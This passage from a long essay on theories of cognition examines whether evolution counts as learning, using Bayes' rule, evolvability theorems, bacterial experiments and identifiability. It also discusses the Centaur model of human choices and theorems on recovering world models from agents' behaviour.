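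His theory does go beyond the textbooks in one claim, that generators use heuristics. The standard view is that mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, so evidence from evolution could count against him here. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published a relevant experiment in 1943. They grew separate cultures of the bacterium *E. coli* and then exposed each one to a virus that kills it. If contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant, all the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. If resistance arose from chance mutations while the cultures were still growing, most cultures should have had few survivors or none, and a culture with an early mutation should have had many survivors descended from the mutant.

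In one run of twenty bacterial cultures exposed to a virus, eleven had no survivors and one had 107. The average was about 11. If the bacteria had become resistant in response to the virus, the survivors would have been spread by chance around that average, and only about one culture in 85,000 would have had none. So resistance was not a response to the virus.

Luria and Delbrück's experiment is a proper test because the two hypotheses predicted different numbers. It rules out a generator that responds to the present threat, at least in this case. A defender can still say that a heuristic generator could instead favour the kinds of change that were useful in the past, and the experiment can't show whether it does.

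### Selection has the form of Bayes' rule

There is a better argument for treating evolution as a kind of learning, and it comes from mathematics. Population biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe how selection changes a population. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $w_i$ is the fitness of that type, here its average number of offspring, then its share in the next generation is

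$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,w_i}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean fitness of the whole population.

Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $H_i$ after seeing evidence $E$, is

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)},\qquad P(E)=\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k)$$

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that the replicator equation and Bayes' rule are the same formula. A type's share of the population takes the place of a hypothesis's probability, and the type's fitness takes the place of the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

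Take two types that each make up half of a population, one with fitness 2 and the other with fitness 1:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share before selection | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fitness | 2 | 1 |
| Share × fitness | 1 | 1/2 |
| Divided by mean fitness, 3/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who gives two hypotheses equal probability and then sees evidence twice as likely under the first should also end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A fitness of 2 can't itself be a probability, but Bettencourt and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, write fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 and a factor of 2.5, the fitnesses are 2 and 1 again, and the factor cancels when we compute the shares. On this reading, each type amounts to a model of its environment, and the types whose models predict the environment better leave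 more offspring.

The equivalence is exact but less informative than it looks. Suppose somebody keeps half of her savings in an account that doubles and half in one that pays nothing. Her shares also go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, but nobody would call that inference. The replicator equation describes the shares of any quantities that grow in proportion to their size. Iacovacci (2026) makes this point in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* and adds that Shalizi himself preferred to state the analogy in the other direction, with Bayesian updating as one more process that follows the replicator equation. Harper, who is more sympathetic to the idea of evolution as inference, says that the replicator equation needs no biological assumptions. That makes it very general, but also means that biological observations can't do much to support it.

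The two formulas also differ in some cases. In evolution, the fitness of a type can depend on how common the other types are. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp does well while such flies are rare, and worse once birds have eaten enough of them to stop avoiding the pattern. Harper therefore calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation, since a hypothesis doesn't become less probable just because many people believe it. The equation also assumes an infinite population. In a real population of a few hundred, a good type can disappear by chance, which doesn't happen to the probability of a hypothesis.

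The most important omission is mutation. If $x_i$ is zero, $x_i'$ is zero too, so selection alone can never introduce a new type. Similarly, a Bayesian reasoner never thinks of a hypothesis that wasn't on her list. Shalizi proved that when none of her hypotheses is true, her probabilities concentrate, under certain conditions, on the ones closest to the truth. In one of his examples, her predictions become accurate even though she keeps giving the wrong answer to a basic question about the process she is predicting. The equivalence covers how candidates are selected but not how they are generated, which is a large gap for a theory that defines cognition as devising new methods.

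### Adding mutation

Suppose that a tenth of each type's offspring turn into the other type. Selection first changes the shares to 2/3 and 1/3, and mutation then changes them to about 63 and 37 percent:

$$0.9\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.633$$

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection combined with mutation corresponds to a step in a *hidden Markov model*, a standard way of tracking something that changes and can't be seen directly, rather than to a single application of Bayes' rule. A navigator in fog becomes surer of her position each time she hears a foghorn, and less sure between foghorns because the current carries the boat along. Selection corresponds to the foghorn and mutation to the growing doubt. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) develops the same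 correspondence for traits that vary continuously, such as body size.

Iacovacci says that mutation breaks the analogy between evolution and Bayesian inference. That seems a bit strong, since tracking a moving target is ordinary Bayesian inference too. But when the target moves, uncertainty about its position should spread in the direction of the movement and at the right speed. Mutation rates depend largely on the chemistry of copying DNA, and there is no general reason why they should match the way the environment changes. If they don't match, the population follows a Bayesian procedure with a wrong model of how the environment changes.

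Iacovacci proposes that evolution is a process of causal inference instead. When a bacterium divides and one of its offspring carries a mutation, the two are almost identical except for that mutation, rather like a control and a treated patient in a clinical trial. The difference between their fitnesses is the effect of the mutation. He then splits the change in mean fitness over one generation into two parts:

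$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}+\frac{E[w\,\tau]}{\bar w}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of fitness in the population, and $\tau$ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes in each type's offspring. In the example, selection raises mean fitness by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167. Mutation lowers the fitness of the fitter type's offspring by 0.1 on average and raises that of the other type's offspring by 0.1, but the fitter type has twice as many offspring, so the second term is −0.05/1.5, or about −0.033. Mean fitness therefore rises by 0.133, from 1.5 to 1.633, which matches the mean calculated from the shares of 63 and 37 percent.

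His proof covers organisms with a single set of genes that reproduce without sex in an unchanging environment. Within those limits, a Bayesian and Iacovacci would calculate the same shares for the next generation, so counting bacteria can't settle their disagreement about whether the process is learning from evidence or estimating the effects of treatments. Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, agrees with Arjonilla García that intelligence has its roots in trial and error, and names evolution as the process that has succeeded this way, but he rejects Bayesian accounts of intelligence. So people who find something like intelligence or inference in evolution don't agree on what it consists of.

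### Which targets can evolution reach?

Dehghani borrows an example from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in which a thousand on/off switches must all be in the right position. Someone who must set all of them at once, and learns only whether the whole combination is right, needs about $10^{301}$ seconds at one try per second. If she can see whether each switch is right, she can set them one after another in about 500 seconds, or all at the same time in about one. Dehghani uses this to argue for trial and error over design, but all three procedures are trial and error, and the drop from $10^{301}$ seconds to 500 comes from the feedback on each switch.

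The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this kind of observation into a theory in *Evolvability* (2009). He treats an organism as a rule for responding to its conditions, for example by making a protein exactly when signals A and C are both present. For a given environment there is an *ideal function* $f$, which gives the best response to every combination of signals. An organism with the rule $r$ has the performance

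$$\mathrm{Perf}(r)=\sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x)$$

where $f(x)$ and $r(x)$ are either +1 or −1, and $D(x)$ is how often the combination $x$ occurs. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In every generation, mutation produces a limited number of altered rules and selection favours those that score measurably better. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions *evolvable* if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point within a reasonable number of generations. "Reasonable" means that the number grows as some fixed power of the number of signals, and doesn't double with every signal added.

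He proved that rules of the form "respond when all of these signals are present" are evolvable if every combination of signals is equally common, but that parity rules are not. Suppose that the organism needs a protein exactly when an odd number of the signals A, B and C are present. A mutant that responds to an odd number of A and B is right when C is absent and wrong when C is present. Each happens half the time, so its score is 0. A mutant that responds to A alone also scores 0. As with the all-or-nothing switches, selection cannot favor one of these mutants over the other, and with 50 signals there are about $10^{15}$ sets to try. A student shown individual cases with the correct responses could work out the rule from not much more than 50 of them by solving simple equations.

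In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman proved that evolution can match exactly those learning algorithms that have no access to individual cases and can only measure how well a proposed rule agrees with the correct responses on average. If the frequencies of the conditions are fixed in advance, evolution can reach everything that an algorithm could learn from any kind of average, again within reasonable limits. A single evolutionary mechanism that has to work whatever the frequencies are can do less. For example, it fails on rules that respond when a weighted sum of signals passes some threshold, although algorithms that can use other kinds of average can learn these.

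These theorems give "evolution learns" content that the replicator equation doesn't, because they identify what evolution can't learn. They still assume a fixed ideal function and allow mutation to be any efficient computation. Feldman uses this freedom to construct a mutation procedure that carries out the steps of a learning algorithm. Nobody has shown that mutations in real genomes do anything similar. The theorems therefore establish limits on what mutation and selection could achieve with a suitable mutation generator, but biologists still have to find out what generators organisms have.

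Feldman's result also poses a problem for the three-component theory. An algorithm that queries averages can learn the same things as a process that keeps a population of variants, without having to keep one itself. What a system can learn therefore doesn't show whether it contains a generator and a selector.

### What bacteria do in flasks

Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain in February 1988. Every day, his team moved one percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where it multiplied a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they froze samples, which they can revive and grow in the same flask as the descendants to compare how fast each grows. After 50,000 generations, the descendants grew roughly 70 percent faster than the ancestor and were still improving, though more slowly than at first.

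The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't consume when oxygen is present. It took more than 30,000 generations for one of the twelve populations to evolve the ability. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that they had revived frozen samples from earlier generations to find out why it took so long. If a single very rare mutation was responsible, bacteria from any period should have been equally likely to repeat the step. They tested 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, and none acquired the ability. Later samples from the same population acquired it significantly more often. The population had evidently picked up at least one earlier mutation that made the step possible, or at least much easier. Another laboratory later obtained citrate users within about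 a hundred generations by selecting for them directly, so the conditions in Lenski's flasks also contributed to the delay.

Lenski's frozen bacteria let researchers rerun evolution from an earlier point and check whether the same trait appears again. Psychologists can't do this with a person who has had an idea, so the frozen samples are probably better than anything available for brains for studying how a process produces something new. But they are less useful for testing the three-component theory. Arjonilla García could call the use of citrate a new method, and so a product of cognition in his sense, while other biologists call it an adaptation that depended on the population's history. Both descriptions fit the results, and both would still have fitted if citrate users had appeared in the first year or had never appeared.

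The generator is a more promising place to look for a heuristic. Mutation rates rose sharply in about half of Lenski's populations, which shows that the generator can itself evolve. But a higher rate hardly counts as a heuristic, because it just produces more variants of every kind, most of them useless.

Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey came closer to one in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They required populations of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between producing cellulose and not producing it. A lineage that failed to switch in time died out, and a copy of a more successful lineage replaced it. The experiment lasted about three years, and the team analysed more than 500 mutations. In one lineage, they found a short stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as it had in the original strain. Copying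 errors there readily added or removed a repeated sequence, which switched cellulose production off and on. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar stretches of DNA, which help them evade their hosts' immune systems.

The environment alternated between two demands, and the mutations that the lineage produced most readily had come to be the ones that switched it between the two responses. Experience had changed which mutations were common. This doesn't conflict with Luria and Delbrück's result, because individual mutations still happened whether or not the bacteria needed them at that moment.

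This is the best evidence so far for the view that evolution has a heuristic generator, and the experiment could have turned out otherwise. But the hypermutable stretch appeared in one lineage, after a long series of earlier mutations, and it helps with only one switch. The experimenters had also arranged for whole lineages to compete, so a conventional biologist can explain the outcome as ordinary selection of blind mutations, acting on lineages as well as on cells. On that account, evolution produced the heuristic in this experiment, whereas the three-component theory would need every evolving system to have one as a component.

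### Does evolution have a goal?

A critic can accept all of these results and still deny that evolution is cognitive, on the grounds that it has no foresight, nothing in it represents a goal, and no single agent does the thinking. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines the last two points in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they speak of Mother Nature choosing a design. He thinks the first can be justified if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning its traits serve a common goal. A bird's wings, eyes and nest-building all contribute to its survival and reproduction. But some genes spread by getting into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs in ways that harm the organism, and to that extent the organism lacks unity of purpose.

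Okasha is more sceptical about treating selection as an agent, because selection doesn't reliably maximise anything. It can even lower average fitness, the most obvious candidate for its goal. For example, if some bacteria release an enzyme that breaks down food for all the bacteria nearby, others that stop making the enzyme save energy and can take over, and the whole population then grows more slowly.

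Harper's paper contains a possible answer, although he doesn't offer it as one. Suppose a population has a stable mixture of types, which recovers when a few individuals of another kind invade. Harper proves that near this mixture, a certain measure of the distance between it and the current population always decreases. So selection reduces this distance even where average fitness falls. But a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also loses height until it comes to rest, and few people would conclude that the marble has a goal. In both cases we identify the "goal" by working out where the process ends up.

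David Fogel, who helped develop evolutionary methods for engineering problems, didn't think that a represented goal was necessary. In *Evolutionary Computation* (1995), he defined intelligence as a system's ability to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments. For him the learner is an evolving line of organisms, its goal is survival, and its genes hold what it has learned. This answers the complaint that there is no agent by treating the line as the agent. It doesn't fully answer Okasha, since the bacteria that stop making the enzyme can survive while harming the line as a whole. The definition also depends on the word "adapt" to exclude rocks, which survive longer than most species.

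In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry point out that a learning system doesn't need foresight. A neural network adjusts its connections in response to past examples and can then handle new ones that resemble them in the right ways. They argue that evolution can do the same when selection changes how genes regulate each other, because past selection then influences which new forms are likely to appear. In computer simulations by Watson and others, gene networks that had evolved toward several target patterns could later produce new patterns of the same family. Barnett, Meister and Rainey's bacteria are a modest laboratory example of past selection shaping future variation.

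This is a good reply to the objection about foresight. It shows that evolution learns in the same sense as a neural network, which the replicator equation could not show. But people who think cognition requires representations will be no more willing to call a gene network cognitive than a slime mould.

### What evolution can and cannot test

Biologists can use evolution to test a general theory that makes definite claims about how systems search. If one claim is that every cognitive system biases its generator towards changes that helped before, they can look for the bias, measure how long it takes to appear, and rerun the experiment from frozen samples. They could also test whether a population can evolve one of Valiant's parity rules. If a population reliably evolved such a rule with 50 signals, at the speed he proved impossible, then either something other than selection on average performance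 was at work or the signals weren't equally common. The experimenter would have to rule out the second explanation.

The three-component theory, as Arjonilla García states it, predicts nothing this specific. Evolution can support its claim that a generator, a selector and a substrate are enough to produce new solutions, which biologists already believed, but not its claim that every cognitive system needs them. Testing that second claim would require looking at systems that might work without them, and evolution by natural selection can't be one because variation and selection are part of its definition.

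The fact that evolution produced brains doesn't show that brains themselves work by variation and selection. Evolution also produced the heart, which pumps blood without trying out variants. Brains may well work by generating variants and selecting among them, but finding that out requires studying brains.

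## Why can several theories fit the same behaviour equally well?

Psychologists mostly study brains from the outside, by giving people tasks and recording their answers. If a brain works by generating variants and selecting among them, one might expect its answers to show this. A little probability theory suggests that they may not. (The example is made up and doesn't come from Arjonilla García's thesis.)

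Suppose a system has to give one of several answers. Its generator proposes answer $x$ with probability $g(x)$, and its selector accepts the proposal with probability $s(x)$. After a rejection the generator tries again, and only the accepted answer leaves the system. The probability that an observer receives $x$ is then

$$p(x)=\frac{g(x)\,s(x)}{\sum_y g(y)\,s(y)}$$

The observer's data depend only on the product $g(x)\,s(x)$. Take any positive function $h(x)$, multiply the generator's probabilities by it and divide the acceptance rates by it:

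$$g'(x)=\frac{g(x)\,h(x)}{\sum_y g(y)\,h(y)},\qquad s'(x)=c\,\frac{s(x)}{h(x)}$$

The constant $c$ only has to be small enough to keep every acceptance rate at or below one. The new system gives every answer exactly as often as the old one. Here are three systems that do so with the answers A, B and C:

| Generator proposes A, B, C | Selector accepts A, B, C | Answers A, B, C | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|
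| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 2/7, 1/7 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.48, 0.36 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |

The system in the top row has an uninformed generator and a strict selector, while the one in the bottom row has a well-informed generator and a selector that has no effect because it accepts everything. Under the three-component theory, only the top system has a working selector, but someone who saw a million answers from each system could not tell which was which.

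A defender could say that the generator in the bottom row must have got its proportions from somewhere, probably past selection. In Arjonilla García's terms, that system would now be using intelligence, while the one in the top row might still be engaged in cognition. His theory depends on this distinction, but we can't see it in the answers.

Counting the rejected trials separates the top system from the bottom one, but it doesn't quite show that the selector favours good answers. A fourth system could propose A, B and C in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reject 11 out of every 21 proposals at random. Its answers and number of trials would match those of the top system. To tell the two apart, an observer has to see which proposals are rejected, because the top system never rejects A, whereas most of the fourth system's rejected proposals are A.

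Statisticians call a mechanism *identifiable* from a given kind of data if those data can distinguish it from the alternatives. In this example, the selector is identifiable from a full record of the proposals and what happened to each one, but not from the answers alone.

### Machines, images and memory

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved a more general result in 1956. He considered an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine with a finite number of internal states and read its outputs, but can't open it. Moore showed that for any such experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. For example, someone who has inserted 900 coins can't tell a vending machine that delivers a drink for every coin from one that stops after a thousand.

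The theorem has a more encouraging counterpart. Some experiment will identify the machine if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and the machine can always get from any state to any other. Even then, the experiment can't separate machines that always behave alike. For example, if a vending machine switches between two internal states with every coin but delivers the same drink in both, no number of coins will reveal that it has two states. For a brain, any realistic limit on the number of states would be so large that nobody could finish the experiment.

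Gershenson argues from equivalences like these that most accepted theories could in principle model any cognitive system as precisely as we like. One can build a network of simulated neurons that seems to follow rules, or write rules that imitate an animal that has none. For any function a theorist wants to model, infinitely many functions with one more variable reproduce it exactly. Gershenson therefore recommends using all the approaches together. That is sensible advice for understanding a particular animal, but his conclusion is a problem for a theory that claims every cognitive system has one particular set of parts.

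In psychology, the best-known dispute of this kind was about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two had the same shape. The time people took rose steadily with the angle between the figures, by roughly a second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Other psychologists thought that the mind stores descriptions, more like sentences than pictures. In 1978, John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. Let $f$ translate each image into a description without losing information, and let $T$ be the operation of turning an image by one degree. Then the operation

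$$T^{*}=f\,T\,f^{-1}$$

does for descriptions what $T$ does for images. If the theorist also assumes that $T^{*}$ takes as long as $T$, the description theory predicts the same answers after the same delays.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn published replies the following year. One objection was that translating back and forth takes extra steps, so an imitation of this kind may be slower than the original. Another was that the description theory's predictions are copied from the image theory. An image theorist has a reason to expect larger rotations to take longer, since a turning object passes through the positions in between, while the description theorist has to add the delay as a separate assumption. The second objection seems fair, but it concerns which theory explains the results better. Anderson claimed that both could fit them, and he allowed that physiological evidence might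 decide between them.

Pylyshyn also distinguished two degrees of agreement between a model and a person. A model is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also produces them by the same procedure. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, lists relative complexity, errors and intermediate states among the evidence psychologists use to look for strong equivalence. The rejected proposals in the earlier example are intermediate states. Relative complexity and errors can help when two children both multiply correctly most of the time. If one takes longer on bigger numbers and sometimes forgets to carry, while the other is equally fast on everything she has memorised and gets the rest wrong, they are probably using different methods.

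But response times can also mislead. In 1966, Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether a further digit was on the list. Each extra digit on the list lengthened the response time by about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. He concluded that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time and always go through the whole list.

In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that a system making all the comparisons at once can produce the same times. Suppose that in the one-at-a-time system each comparison takes a random time with an exponential distribution and an average of $1/v$. For $n$ digits the average total is $n/v$. The simultaneous system has the same overall capacity $v$, which it shares equally among the comparisons still running. With $k$ of them left, each finishes at the rate $v/k$, and the next one to finish takes on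 average

$$\frac{1}{k\times v/k}=\frac{1}{v}$$

The whole list again takes $n/v$ on average, and the total times have the same distribution. With $1/v$ at 38 milliseconds, both systems reproduce Sternberg's straight line.

Townsend and others went on to design experiments that can answer the question. One approach is to make two of the comparisons harder, separately and together. If each change alone adds 50 milliseconds in a one-at-a-time system, both together add 100. In a simultaneous system that has to wait for its slowest comparison, the two delays overlap, so together they usually add less. The method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't slow the other down. A system that shares its capacity among comparisons may violate this assumption, so the experimenter needs independent grounds for it.

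Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found the same difficulty in working out what an agent wants. In 2018 they described an agent's behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which is how it turns a reward into actions. Someone who loses every game of draughts may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, and both explanations fit every game equally well. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour.

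Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because some explanations that nobody would accept are about as simple as any can be. For example, one can say that the agent wants to do exactly what it does and plans perfectly, or that it wants nothing and just happens to act this way. The planner and reward in their proof correspond loosely to a generator and a selector, since one can change either and compensate with the other. To narrow down the explanations, an observer has to assume something about the agent beforehand, such as how competent it is.

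### How much is a good fit worth?

Even if a theory's rivals are contrived, its fit to the data may be weak evidence for it. In a widely read 2000 critique of using good fits to support theories, Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are, or whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. A parabola fits any three points with different horizontal positions, so a perfect fit to three points isn't evidence that something moves along a parabola.

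The example with three answers shows how easily several theories can fit the same behaviour. The frequencies of A, B and C give only two independent numbers, because they must add up to one. A theorist who can choose both the generator and the selector has five numbers to adjust: two proposal probabilities and three acceptance rates. She can therefore fit any frequencies perfectly. Even if she fixed the generator at 1/3 for each answer before looking at the data, she could still do so by adjusting the acceptance rates. The data can contradict her theory only if she commits to both the generator and the selector beforehand, for instance by estimating the acceptance rates in one task and using them to predict the answers in another.

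Statisticians can penalise theories for this sort of flexibility. Psychologists can also test a fitted model on data that weren't used to fit it, which is how the most ambitious recent model of human behaviour earned its reputation.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a computer model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers collected 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed them into ordinary language. The collection, called Psych-101, includes gambling, memory and categorisation tasks, among others. A typical transcript explains two slot machines to the participant, then records which one she picked and how many points she won on each turn.

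The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict the participants' choices. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of that number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whose data they had held back from training. The score was the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant actually made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores about 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the untrained Llama 0.58, and a set of established cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task, 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual choice of about 64 percent for Centaur and 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur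 did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that Centaur had not seen in training:

| New material | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

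These are real predictions, so Roberts and Pashler's complaint applies to them much less than to a curve drawn through known points. In another test, Centaur played a gambling task by itself, with its own choices fed back to it, and earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people. As it should, it also predicted people's choices in simple economic games better than those of an artificial agent with similar statistics, getting 64 percent right for people and 35 percent for the agent.

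Centaur predicts human choices in these experiments better than any of the specialised theories it was compared with, but researchers disagree about whether that makes it a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues call a model of this kind a first step towards a unified theory, and suggest using it to guide the search for one. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads away from one, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Several of them work on cognitive architectures in Newell's tradition, so they have a stake in the question, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

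Orr and colleagues object mainly that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory such as Soar rules out some results. No serious theory of memory allows memories that become easier to retrieve the longer one waits, or better recall of long lists than of short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that a model built like Centaur could reproduce such results if they were in its training data, as it could probably reproduce anything with some regularity in it. They note that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. This comparison is a bit unfair, because Centaur's training changed only the parameters added to Llama, but there are about ten of those per choice, which is still a lot.

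In this dispute, "Centaur" refers to both a training method and the finished model. The method, which trains a large network on transcripts, is very flexible, and its success provides little evidence about how minds work. The finished model has fixed parameters and can be wrong, as its 35 percent result with the artificial agent shows. Its good predictions confirm that its parameters capture regularities in human choices, but they don't confirm any account of what produces those regularities, because nobody derived the parameters from such an account.

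Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur outside the ordinary range of human performance. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. In a reaction-time task, it could be prompted to respond within a millisecond, which no human nervous system can manage. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur had learned to predict people's results on them without acquiring the memory limit that produces those results. These tests are a good way to separate models that agree on typical data, because a model's prediction about 256 digits depends on whether its mechanism includes a memory limit.

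Centaur also didn't do the same tasks as people. In a go/no-go task, for example, participants press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others, under time pressure, whereas Centaur receives a written description of the task. As Orr and colleagues point out, nobody has given the written versions to people, so we don't know how well even people working from the text would match the original data.

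*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one may be equivalent in their outputs, so anyone who infers a human-like mind from matching behaviour has already assumed that behaviour is what counts. That assumption needs a defence, such as Dennett's intentional stance. But a theory about generators and selectors makes a claim about a system's internal workings, and matching behaviour isn't enough to establish that on anyone's view.

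### Equivalence depends on what we can observe

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that people draw far too pessimistic a conclusion from results like Moore's and Anderson's. Two theories are equivalent only relative to what observers can currently detect and the auxiliary assumptions they currently accept, and both of these change. Before the telescope, astronomers could not see the phases of Venus, which later ruled out the traditional version of the Earth-centred system.

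They also denied that evidence for a theory has to be among its own predictions. The theory of continental drift implies that regions of the Earth once had very different climates, and that old rocks in a given place are magnetised in a different direction from young ones. Measurements of magnetism support the theory, and through it they support the claim about climates, even though that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism. So a rival that made all the same predictions about climate could still be less well supported.

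This second argument helps a general theory of cognition if the theory's parts are closely connected. If the same principles made precise, successful predictions about both bacteria and rats, success with bacteria would make the theory more credible for rats, and vice versa, even if a rival theory of rats alone fitted the rat data equally well. The three-component theory isn't precise enough to benefit much. Laudan and Leplin also can't guarantee that the observation needed to decide between two theories will ever become possible. But the equivalences in this section mostly concern one kind of data, and changing the task is sometimes enough to distinguish the theories.

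The task with the spaceships and the magic carpets is a good example. In the spaceship version, a player chooses between two ships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other. Suppose ship V makes one of its rare flights to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. If she repeats whatever choice led to treasure, she takes V again. If she uses a model of which ship usually goes where, she takes the other ship, which is more likely to return her to the treasure. If the ships always flew to their own planets, both strategies would lead her to take V again after finding treasure with it. People produce both patterns and mixtures of them, and so does Centaur.

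Whether an experiment can separate rival theories depends on which mechanisms those theories may include. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a player who learns more elaborate habits, without planning ahead, can make choices that look as if they were planned using a model of the task. Experimenters can rule out some of these habits by changing the task.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

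Roboticists have long disagreed about whether intelligence needs models at all. Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without any inner representation of the surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use only the agent's behaviour to prove that this is impossible under certain conditions.

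A robot in a room with a button can show how the proof works. Pressing the button opens a door with some probability $p$, which the robot's observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. If it first steps left, it succeeds when the door opens at most $r$ times in ten presses. If it first steps right, it succeeds when the door opens more than $r$ times. The robot has to choose between them before it presses the button.

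Suppose $p$ is 0.3. The chance of at most two openings is about 38 percent, so for $r=2$ a perfect robot steps right. The chance of at most three is about 65 percent, so for $r=3$ it steps left. From this switch alone, the observer can work out that $p$ is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses instead of ten, the range would narrow to about 0.296 to 0.306. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the observer recovers a complete model of how the robot's world responds to its actions.

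The theorem covers imperfect agents too. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

$$\bigl|\hat P-P\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the *depth* of the goals, the largest number of steps that must happen in order, and $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ has at least 90 percent of the best possible chance of achieving each goal. If $P=0.3$ and the goals are 101 steps deep, the error for this agent is at most about 0.07. Agents that handle deeper goals must have better models, although their estimates of rare events can still be poor.

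The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change. The agent must have at least two actions, see the state completely, never act at random, and perform well on the relevant goals. The proof doesn't cover an agent that only pursues immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. For example, to open a door with one press, the agent only needs to know which button is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

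Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the conditions. The agent may act at random and may see only part of the state, as long as it achieves more than half of the best possible chance of success. If half were enough, the agent could toss a coin at every choice, and its behaviour would reveal nothing. Cifuentes admits that the result for partial observability is counterintuitive, because it covers even an agent that sees nothing. The result holds because the goals concern the real state of the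 world, so the agent can reach one without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent sees, it may not need a world model. Penalising slowness might also make the theorem false.

Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its behaviour, but they assume that the observer sets the agent's goals and knows that the agent is good at reaching them. Without such assumptions, they point out, one can assign a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour doesn't determine what an agent wants or how well it plans.

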